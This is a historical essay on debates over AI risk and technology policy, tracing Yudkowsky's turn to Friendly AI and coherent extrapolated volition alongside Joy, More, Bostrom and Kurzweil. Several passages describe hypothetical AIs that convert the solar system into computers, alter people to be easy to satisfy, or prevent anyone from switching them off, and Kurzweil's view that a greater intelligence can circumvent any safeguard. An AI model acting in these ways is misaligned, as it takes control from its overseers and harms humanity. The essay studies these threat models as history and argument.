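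Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to follow the intentions behind its programmers' instructions rather than a list of rules. Those intentions included having it correct the programmers' own mistakes. He illustrated the idea with an imaginary planet where people fight political battles over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so an AI that shared their aim could settle the question by checking the facts. Ideally, a Friendly AI would act well even if every programmer had misunderstood what acting well required. If a later researcher found a better philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match.

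If all the programmers agree, what makes them mistaken? Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised this problem in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He complained that the guidelines the Institute drew from the book relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

Yudkowsky already knew the kind of story now common in books about AI risk, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity on the way. He answered that the story disturbs people only because they all recognise the result as unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood whatever lets people recognise this, its design might not need compromises. But a machine could recognise that people would call its plan unfriendly and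 carry it out anyway. Yudkowsky knew this, since much of the book is about goal systems, but he treated it as an engineering problem that a small team could solve in time.

His views on policy had barely changed. The table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) with a minus, and selective support for the right projects with a plus. Goertzel, later one of his main opponents, wrote a blurb calling the book "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

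*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is scathing about this period. Yudkowsky had discovered that AI could be dangerous, but this changed almost nothing about his plans. The Institute dropped open source but still meant to start writing code as soon as it had enough money. Friendly AI made it easier for him to doubt his old theory, because it gave him a fallback if the theory was false. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, and each time find a new justification for the same plan.

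### Good guys and bad guys

*Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) attributes the plan's survival to the simple picture of history Yudkowsky grew up with. In that picture, scientists and engineers had raised living standards, and people who feared what they did not understand had opposed them at every step, from smallpox vaccination to nuclear power. He was especially suspicious of people who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he thought they wanted applause or an excuse to regulate.

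The post is weaker evidence than it may seem that Yudkowsky got this attitude from the Extropians. He credits it to his father, who used to say that under the present system the government would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. He also credits Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology that he read at nine. He therefore already held the attitude when he joined the Extropian list at seventeen, though the Extropians shared it and presumably strengthened it.

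Yudkowsky's faith in technology first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts said that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, and talked of unassailable diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear bomb, and realized for the first time that the human species might not survive. He now had a deadline for building AI, though he observed in 2008 that he had been planning to hurry anyway.

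He gave up only some of his earlier views. In 2008 he still thought that regulators did more harm than good in medicine, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year but caused at least 20,000. He also still doubted that governments could do anything sensible about Friendly AI, though he no longer believed that scientists and private companies would do better. He was thus still sceptical of governments six years after his turn to safety, so his present call for them to stop AI development cannot date from that turn.

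### Late 2002

By his own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any intelligence behind it. He already knew of two processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and had thought of them as opposites. The third example made him see that all three were what he called optimisation processes, meaning anything that steers the future into a small range of possible outcomes.

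This removed the appeal of his old theory, because the definition does not specify which region an optimiser steers towards. An optimising machine needs a model that connects actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. Its makers can improve the model indefinitely without changing the ranking. The machine would steer towards a galaxy of paperclips as competently as towards anything else. In 2001 Yudkowsky had not been sure that such a superintelligence was possible, and had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution. Bostrom had told him in 1998 that it was possible, using park benches instead of paperclips, but Yudkowsky lacked a way of thinking about intelligence that did not already include good judgement.

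He then reconsidered the AI he had proposed in 1997 and decided that it would have killed everyone. In 1998 he had expected such a machine to do nothing if its reasoning about goals failed. He now thought it would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. That makes sense, since a machine built to prepare for a goal it never finds would keep gathering means forever.

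Yudkowsky (2008) concluded in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He had always had arguments for taking the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but he now thought they were beside the point because, as he put it, nature "was allowed to kill me". He reasoned that having good reasons for stepping on a landmine does not affect the explosion, and that even the most careful project available could fall short of what the problem required.

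Documents from the time loosely support Yudkowsky's dating. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, dated 15 June 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) was still criticising Kurzweil for not using his resources to accelerate the singularity. By May 2004 he was warning that careless AI projects would wipe out humanity. The change must have come between those dates, unless he already saw acceleration and safety as compatible in June 2002, which he may have. One commenter in 2008 remembered most of the change happening a year earlier than Yudkowsky dated it, and recalled intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. The commenter may have been thinking of when Yudkowsky began to work on safety, rather than when he stopped planning to write code.

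Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also thought that researchers without a concrete design would miss important problems. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is true, but it doesn't answer Legg's objection that someone else would build AGI first. If others are about to build an AGI that will kill everyone, refusing to build one is not enough, and a careful researcher must either find a safe way to build it first or stop them.

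### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky asked what a Friendly AI should do if someone managed to build one. He warned that the hardest part of the problem was giving an AI any stable goal that would not lead it to wipe people out. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

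Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then look for the wishes on which these predictions agree. Three measures tell it how far to trust the result:

| Measure | What it records |
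|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now |

The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that people's distant, barely comprehensible future selves could warn against a mistake but not easily order anything strange. If the predictions were too chaotic, the AI would shut down safely. Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that the AI should be free to revise them too. CEV was supposed to be only a starting point that would let humanity choose what should replace it.

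Readers found this hard to follow. In June 2004 Michael Roy Ames wrote on SL4 that the volition was data the AI would use to work out what people wanted. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with the separate goal of satisfying people might alter them to make them easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as approximations of what extrapolated humanity would decide.

Although Yudkowsky later treated his 1997 argument with contempt, CEV keeps part of it. In both, people do not know what is best, and a more intelligent machine works it out for them. In 1997 he expected the answer to come from logic that any mind could follow, but in 2004 he wanted the machine to derive it from human brains. This change fixes the step where the first argument failed, but it adds the assumption that people's wishes would agree if they knew and thought more. Yudkowsky had little evidence for this, and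 he conceded that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish and vote to disenfranchise the rest.

For this reason he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. The programmers could not adjust the outcome to their taste, because he regarded that as taking over the world. To test whether his rules were fair, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared making a mistake. He reasoned that he should not write his own morality into an AI, since he would not want them to write in theirs.

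### The disputes on SL4

Christian Rovner, a self-described pure libertarian, raised the most Extropian objection. He disliked that a majority of extrapolated people could coerce a minority, and wanted certain rights to hold whatever anyone thought. Yudkowsky had once been so strict a libertarian that he ruled out even the smallest effect on another person without consent. He answered that a collective decision could later grant every individual full independence, whereas a system of separate individual wishes could never become collective by vote. He admitted that if libertarianism was right, he was wrong to risk it. Samantha Atkins asked, much as More had in 1999, why humanity should not improve itself instead of receiving an alien "gift". Yudkowsky replied that CEV would give people a breathing space to grow up.

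He was less patient with speculation. Anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what kind of world CEV would produce had to donate to the Institute first, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity, though pointing out problems remained free. As with the ban on his singularitarian list in 1999, he evidently thought such talk kept people from working.

Goertzel's disagreement went deeper, because he was building an AGI himself. In February 2004, three months before CEV, Goertzel (2004) proposed a "Joyously Growing, Volition-Respecting AI" in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He named joy, growth and free choice as the values that should guide a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought naming values in advance was the basic error. He mocked designers who arrived with "Four Great Moral Principles" and never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Goertzel's emphasis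 on growth is closer to More's Principles than anything in CEV is, though someone who studied human wishes carefully might well find growth among them.

Hibbard had argued with the Institute on SL4 about whether an AI could work out values for itself, and maintained that values can be derived only from other values. According to Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, Goertzel suggested that the two sides really differed about how quickly the singularity would develop, which may be the main crux. The pace matters because it determines whether anyone could correct a bad first design, and Yudkowsky had already disagreed with Hanson and More about it in 1998. Goertzel later based much of his case against AI doom on the singularity developing gradually.

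Hibbard wanted politics to play a larger part. He accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and compared its members to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. When they asked him for an enforceable regulation for safe AI, he drafted one. In 2005 he thought CEV was clearer than the earlier guidelines but still too dismissive of politics before the singularity. Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Hibbard's view of politics, although he wants governments to forbid superintelligence and Hibbard wanted them to regulate it.

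### What did not change

Yudkowsky never gave up the goal of a posthuman future. In 1999 he had written of becoming or creating humanity's successors, and in 2004 he wrote of "creating and becoming the minds who rethink" humanity's decisions, with galaxies for cities. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he tried to show that a mind could go on having fun forever without getting bored. Even his dispute with Goertzel was between transhumanists. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, listed what the two sides agreed on, starting with the beliefs that involuntary death is bad and avoidable and that humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology.

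He still expected an AI to improve itself until it was far beyond human control, and he still planned for his own institute to build it. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but that they would need at least $100 million a year and nobody was offering it, so the Institute stayed with AI. In 2004 he told Atkins to assign the moral responsibility to "the Singularity Institute and its donors". He called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no extra vote. CEV was an honest attempt to deny them one, but a handful of people would still have chosen the starting point for everyone without asking first.

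He dropped this plan at some point between 2011 and 2023, at least seven years after CEV. In 2011 he still intended to finish the theory, write the AI and run it. By 2023 he was calling for what The You On AI Field Guide's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes as a complete and indefinite halt to advanced AI development, which would also apply to his own institute. The turn to safety did not by itself make him want to stop AI, and for most of the 2000s he wanted to win the race with a safer design.

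In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their conclusion about superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The Field Guide reports that he still believes a superintelligence "done right" could carry the best of humanity into a grander future. This summary is secondhand, but it is consistent with what he has written since 2001. In 2002 he made himself admit that he was not ready, and he now asks the whole world to admit the same. He and More were still arguing in 2026 about whether it should.

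## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technology and the Proactionary Principle, 2000 to 2005

In April 2000, three months after Yudkowsky published his plan to hurry AI, Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* asking scientists to give up dangerous technology. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and software he wrote as a student had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He accepted many of the transhumanists' forecasts and was horrified by them. More's reply led to the Proactionary Principle of 2004. Bostrom shared much of Joy's alarm but proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive.

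### Joy's argument

Joy's worry began in 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and then read his new book. Joy (2000) recounted in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he then read Moravec, who compared the effect of superior robots on humans to that of the North American mammals that reached South America and displaced nearly all the marsupials there. Joy thought computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030.

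Joy's main concern was that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so the harm could keep spreading, unlike that of a bomb, which explodes once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and secret information. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction. Companies would develop them for profit, so the dangers would arrive together with cures and cheap goods.

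Joy considered other ways to avoid the danger. He thought that moving into space would abandon most people on Earth, and that the survivors might take the problem with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Joy also thought that making developers pay for the harm they cause would not work, citing an analysis in which David Forrest pointed out that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere.

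That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not want to give up all new technology, and thought golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took care. But he never specified exactly what to give up, which matters because the same knowledge is often useful for both medicine and weapons.

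Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international ban of 1972. He admitted that enforcing a similar ban on commercial research would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and that companies and individuals would resist the loss of privacy. The example is weaker than he needed, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty but kept developing biological weapons in secret.

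### More's reply

More replied on 7 May in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which the Extropy Institute published on its website. He was annoyed that Joy seemed to have read so little by people who had worked on these dangers for years. He argued that relinquishment could not work and would be wrong even if it could.

Max More thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered both cures and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. If only responsible people stopped, he argued, reckless and hostile people would end up with the most advanced technology. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up and to work on defences. He accepted the narrower, "fine-grained" relinquishment that Kurzweil had recommended in his reply to Joy. One example was Drexler's idea of nanomachines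 that stop working without an ingredient rarely found in nature. But More expected careless developers to ignore such precautions.

More called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with runaway AI. He wanted more thought about how to limit an independent superintelligence, but his main remedy was for people to upgrade themselves with each advance in computing, so that humans and machines never became rivals. This would work only if people could improve about as fast as the machines. More had reason to think they could, because he expected gradual progress, but Yudkowsky expected the machines to far surpass people within hours or weeks.

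More's ethical objection was that relinquishment would prolong illness and hunger for billions. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that kills people one at a time, and thought Joy had underestimated the harm stopping would do. But he also wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might not be the best choice even if it did improve humanity's chances, so better estimates of the risk cannot settle his disagreement with Joy. The Extropian right to experiment does not settle it either, because Joy was worried about experiments that endanger everyone, and human extinction would also end the search for knowledge that More valued.

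### The Proactionary Principle

In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held its Vital Progress Summit to criticise the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. A strong version from 1998 calls for precautions against possible harm even when nobody has established cause and effect, and requires anyone proposing an activity to prove it safe. Participants included Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. More wrote an alternative based on the discussions, and the longevity site Fight Aging! was quoting it by May 2004.

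In *The Proactionary Principle*, More complained that the precautionary principle always assumes the worst about new technology and ignores both natural dangers and the harm that restrictions do. He thought it would have prevented X-rays, electricity and chlorinated water. His principle begins: "People's freedom to innovate technologically is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity." It therefore requires anyone who proposes a restriction to judge risks by the available science, consider the restriction's burdens and the opportunities lost to it, keep it in proportion to the likely harm, and protect people's freedom to experiment.

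More broke this down into seven rules. Suppose a government has to decide whether farmers may grow golden rice, and opponents fear that its added genes will spread to other plants. The rules would apply roughly as follows:

| More's rule | Applied to golden rice |
|---|---|
| 1. Those who want a restriction bear the burden of proof | Opponents must show that the rice does harm |
| 2. Use science, not popular perception, and allow for bias | Trial results count, but unease about modified food does not |
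| 3. Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Vitamin A deficiency already blinds and kills children, which outweighs a conjecture about genes |
| 4. Treat natural and technological risks alike, and count benefits in full | Malnutrition matters as much as a harm caused by engineers |
| 5. Count lost opportunities and the risks of alternatives | Compare the rice with vitamin pills, and count the children who go without while officials decide |
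| 6. Restrict only what is both likely and severe, and in proportion | Perhaps require a gap between fields, but not a ban |
| 7. Rank people above other species, health above environment, near threats above distant ones, and certain or irreversible harms above uncertain or passing ones | Protect children's health ahead of wild plants |

The government would let farmers plant the rice and monitor the results. That seems sensible, since farmers could go back to ordinary rice if it disappointed them, and humanity would survive even if some genes escaped. Joy would probably have agreed. Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles are "not all that different when it comes to formulating public policy". They may be right about milder versions of precaution in cases like this one. But the two principles put the burden of proof on opposite sides, and this decides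 the outcome when evidence is missing, as it usually is for a new technology.

### Errors that nobody survives

Max More wanted people to anticipate dangers, but also to go on "learning by acting". In a July 2005 lecture, he objected that the precautionary principle assumes people can work everything out from an armchair (More 2006). Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium. He thought only trial and error in real life could reveal a technology's risks, so people should try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists. This is good advice for most inventions, because small experiments miss many effects that appear once millions of people use something.

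*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) described a class of dangers for which trial and error fails. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the combined chance of such disasters below 25%. In the journal version, he wrote that for these risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must be proactive, by which he meant foreseeing threats and accepting the costs of preventing them. Two years later, More based his Proactionary Principle on the same word but meant nearly the opposite.

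Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They learned by acting, and no person was hurt because mousepox does not infect humans. People might not get the chance to learn from a similar accident with a human virus. The researchers also published their results, which is normal scientific practice but could help someone who wanted to reproduce them deliberately.

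Bostrom agreed with More that people evade bans. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that replicate in the wild could be fatal. He thought governments had more influence over when technologies arrive than over whether they do, so he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people. Under this approach, vaccines and sensors, for example, should come before new biological weapons.

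Suppose at the current pace a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twenty, leaving the world exposed for ten years. If both are developed twice as fast, the weapon arrives in five years and the defence in ten. The dangerous period is half as long but starts five years sooner. If only the defence is developed twice as fast, it arrives at the same time as the weapon and there is no dangerous period. Delaying the weapon by ten years would have the same effect.

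More had asked for better defences in 2000, so he already supported half of this policy. He supported the other half only where developers restrained themselves voluntarily. Bostrom's position was very far from spontaneous order. He thought that if a country refused to join a strict system of controls on nanotechnology, and persuasion and pressure failed, other states might have to attack it pre-emptively as a last resort.

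Their positions on AI were closer. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the most likely causes of sudden extinction, but he also listed superintelligence among the technologies to develop faster. He reasoned, much as Yudkowsky had in 2000, that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer. In 2002 he therefore favoured faster AI as part of differential development. The policy can support either side of the later dispute, depending on whether one sees superintelligence as a protection or a threat.

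The sociologist Steve Fuller complained in 2015, on the website of the think tank IEET, that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. That fairly describes Bostrom's emphasis, but Bostrom also counted a world government that permanently stopped progress as an existential disaster, because people would never become posthuman. He wanted humanity to survive so that it could have the future More hoped for.

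### Regulators and unseen deaths

More's best defence of his principle is that officials tend to block too much, even if they mean well. In the 2005 lecture, he argued that a regulator who approves a harmful drug may end up on the front pages and lose the job, but one who blocks a useful drug rarely suffers, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved.

He illustrated the first mistake with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and wrongly said the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it. Frances Kelsey, one of the agency's reviewers, had refused to approve the drug, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. Her story fits More's theory of incentives, since the refusal made her famous, but it also shows that regulators are sometimes right to refuse.

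When More asked the Extropians' list in November 2005 for comments on a revised draft, Finney (2005) made a similar point. He doubted that a better principle would help much while regulators faced penalties for failure and little reward for success. As a "toy example", he suggested having regulators profit from the benefits of technologies they allowed and pay for the harm. He also wanted experiments with idea futures, markets in which people bet on forecasts.

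These remedies could improve decisions about drugs, but they do not work for extinction. Nobody would be left to fine the regulator, and Bostrom had observed that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because a winner could never collect. A company also keeps much of the profit from a risky technology while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe, so Bostrom expected markets to provide too little protection against existential risks. Regulators may well be too cautious about ordinary harms while companies are too careless about extinction, so More's criticism of regulators does not by itself justify leaving the decision to developers.

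### Whether the principle covers irreversible harm

More's principle mentions irreversible harm but has no separate rule for it. The 2004 version lists it at the end of rule 7, as one consideration for choosing among restrictions. A proposed restriction must first pass rule 6, which requires the harm to be significantly likely as well as severe. Rule 3 then counts against restrictions meant to prevent human extinction, because extinction cannot be a "known and proven" threat before it happens. The burden of proof creates the same difficulty.

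Rule 7 also recommends the measure with the highest "expectation value", but More told his readers to find this value by putting more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. An expected-value calculation multiplies a harm's probability by its size, so an unlikely harm can come first if it is large enough. A 1% chance of killing six billion people means 60 million expected deaths, about as many as then occurred worldwide each year from all causes, and that would justify a good deal of caution.

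The omission is odd, because More himself pointed out that milder versions of the precautionary principle apply only to serious or irreversible damage, and he rejected those too. More (2005) expanded the seven rules to ten in the November draft. He asked decision-makers to hear from everyone a technology might affect, without giving any of them a veto, and to set a date for reconsidering each decision. Irreversible harm stayed at the end of the ranking rule, and it was still only a ranking criterion in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, the version he published on his blog.

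Yudkowsky (2005) answered the 2005 draft within six hours, and granted that precaution kills more people than More's principle would, and kills them silently. He thought it was right to accept some deaths from new medicines to save more lives, because humanity survives 55 million deaths a year. But he called More's principle "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt", and compared the species to a person who does not age but can still die in an accident. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero, so humanity can last only if the dangerous period is short.

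This argument means that people cannot treat extinction as a side effect to correct later. It does not by itself favour delay, since they could also get through the dangerous period quickly, as Bostrom hoped to do with superintelligence.

The futurist Jamais Cascio tried to supply the missing rule. The blog post *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) quotes his proposal that decisions about promising but possibly dangerous technologies should have "a strong bias towards the ability to step back". Unlike a purely precautionary rule, his proposal also asked people to consider the benefits they would lose by not going ahead. Golden rice would probably pass his test, but a superintelligence that could prevent anyone from switching it off would not. Max More could have added a similar exception to the Proactionary Principle, putting the burden of proof on developers when a mistake might kill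 everyone, and kept his other rules for everything else. He had not done so by 2008, and in 2023 he used the principle to argue against regulating AI.

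## Ray Kurzweil on the dangers of AI, 2005 to 2026

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy in 1998, agrees that AI could wipe people out, and has written since 2005 that no safeguard against it is certain to work. He is still an optimist, because he thinks technology progresses along a predictable curve and expects people to merge with their machines along the way. Unlike Yudkowsky, who has long thought that a single mistake in the first self-improving AI could decide everything, Kurzweil does not expect history to depend on one project or one moment.

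The Extropians read Kurzweil with interest. In February 2001, J. R. Molloy reposted the whole summary of his planned book to their mailing list in case it disappeared from the internet.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next. Kurzweil set out the mathematics in an exchange with Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. Under these assumptions, computing power doubles at regular intervals.

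Spending on computers also grows exponentially, so knowledge accumulates even faster and the doubling time shrinks. Kurzweil called the result a double exponential. His equations imply one, but the solution he printed grows more slowly because its exponent contains the square of time.

He estimated that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. To see how this compounds, suppose each pace had lasted just twelve years:

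| Years | Doubling time | Growth in the period | Growth since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | Three years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 13 to 24 | Two years | 64 times | 1,024 times |
| 25 to 36 | One year | 4,096 times | About 4.2 million times |

At a steady three-year doubling time, power would have grown only 4,096 times in the same 36 years.

Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second and used the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. He predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would come around 2045. He argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's capacity hardly matter. He is right if computing power per dollar doubles every year, since a tenfold error would then move the date by little more than three years.

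In late 2026 the prediction for 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did in 2002. Kurzweil expected AI to come from working out how the brain operates, region by region, but the leading systems came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of mistake in May 2006, when he wrote on SL4 that AI by any route is necessarily more probable than AI by copying the brain, and that Kurzweil's book had "far, far too many details to be true".

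The main objection to extrapolating the curve is that exponential growth ends, as it did when rabbits in Australia multiplied until the land could support no more. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil accepted that computing has limits but thought they were very far off. He calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle be ten million billion times as powerful as all the brains then alive. He also pointed out that engineers had found a new kind of hardware whenever the old one neared its limit. They had done so four times in a century, moving from electromechanical calculators to relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

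This is a good answer to the worry about physics. It is weaker evidence that engineers will always find the next kind of hardware in time, and it does not show that ten times the computing power will change the world ten times as fast.

### More's surge

In the 2002 exchange, More focused on that last gap. He distinguished three meanings people gave to the singularity. It could be a "wall", a point beyond which nobody can usefully predict anything. It could be a runaway AI that leaves humans behind, as Moravec expected. Or it could be the surge that More had predicted in 1998, in which people become posthuman quickly but in stages.

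Max More found Kurzweil's analysis of trends the most persuasive anyone had produced, but thought it described inventions better than their effects. Electricity and the telephone had taken decades to spread. In his consulting work, he saw companies buy powerful software and then fail to benefit because they had not changed how their staff worked. He thought the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones, perhaps by two years or perhaps by twenty.

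More's best guess for the date of the singularity was the middle of the century, which Kurzweil reckoned might be only five years from his own. They differed more over inevitability. More was wary of any argument that progress must arrive by a particular date, and worried about people he called "Passive Singularitarians", who would wait for the singularity as if for salvation. He already knew supporters of life extension who neglected diet and exercise because they expected medicine to rescue them. Kurzweil said he disliked passivity too, but he called halting progress "essentially impossible" and compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river. More replied that even a local, temporary obstacle can kill, for example when religious conservatives halt progress in stem-cell research and a patient dies of a nerve disease.

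### Yudkowsky's complaint and the three schools

In June 2002, Yudkowsky submitted two questions to *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), in which the two men answered questions from the public. He first asked why, if superintelligent AI arrived in 2029, the singularity would not "tear the fabric of human understanding" until the 2040s. Kurzweil said that the machines would first have to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky then asked what the two men would say to the first team about to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted that there would be such a clear threshold, and suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge thought that arms races against the clock would be the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

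Within days Yudkowsky complained on SL4 that Kurzweil wanted to predict the singularity, not influence it. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil took any suggestion that someone could make a good outcome more likely as a hole in his argument, because it implied that the outcome might be bad without that person's effort. He also thought Kurzweil had missed the point of superintelligence. He had asked Kurzweil in person why AIs thinking a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, and Kurzweil had answered that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

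The complaint was partly unfair, because Kurzweil had told More in February that technology could go badly wrong and had spoken of the need to "keep our eye on the ethical ball". His 2005 book would also include a detailed plan for defending against the dangers. But when a programmer in the June chat asked how to help, Kurzweil replied only that the singularity would emerge from thousands of small advances in many fields.

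In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave the disagreement a more useful form. He separated the modest claim of each school from its strong one:

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
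| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter again | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and superintelligence follows rapidly | Good, Yudkowsky |

The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, long after the arrival of superhuman AI, means predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable and assuming that machines will do research at the pace people did. Yudkowsky later wrote that the singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, and that readers should forget the word "singularity".

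Kurzweil and Moravec had already found that a small change in assumptions can turn steady exponential growth into an explosion. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, it doubles at regular intervals. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge takes half as long as the one before and the total becomes infinite within a finite time, as in the series Yudkowsky sent to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Kurzweil admitted that he found this version hard to imagine, so he assumed that real growth would stop short of infinity. Even finite growth could be far too sudden for anyone to react to.

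How fast an intelligence explosion would be is still an open question, though researchers now put it more precisely. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that builds more chips. Improving software takes the least time and building factories takes the most, so the speed of the explosion and the time people have to correct a bad design depend on how far AI can advance through better software alone.

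### Promise and peril in 2005

Kurzweil devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, a term he used mainly for AI. He had avoided discussing engineered diseases in a book he wrote in the 1980s because he feared giving someone the idea. In the later book, he described how self-copying machines could spread unnoticed through the world's plants and animals for weeks and then consume them in about ninety minutes.

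Kurzweil expected later technologies to deal with the dangers of earlier ones. Tiny medical robots would end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and AI would eventually protect people from hostile nanotechnology. But no later technology in this sequence would protect people from AI, as Kurzweil recognised. He called unfriendly AI an even greater existential risk than the others, and wrote that there would be "no absolute protection" against it, because a greater intelligence can always get around measures devised by a lesser one. He thought Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI were useful for discussion but could not guarantee that AI would have human values. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, Kurzweil says AI will be clever enough to keep defences ahead of hostile nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, replies, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil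 agrees.

He nevertheless rejected broad relinquishment, his term for giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology. He thought that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce it and that research would continue underground among the least responsible people. He quoted the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, with evident discomfort, on why nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. But he supported narrower limits, including a ban on most machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and thought that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might sometimes be necessary.

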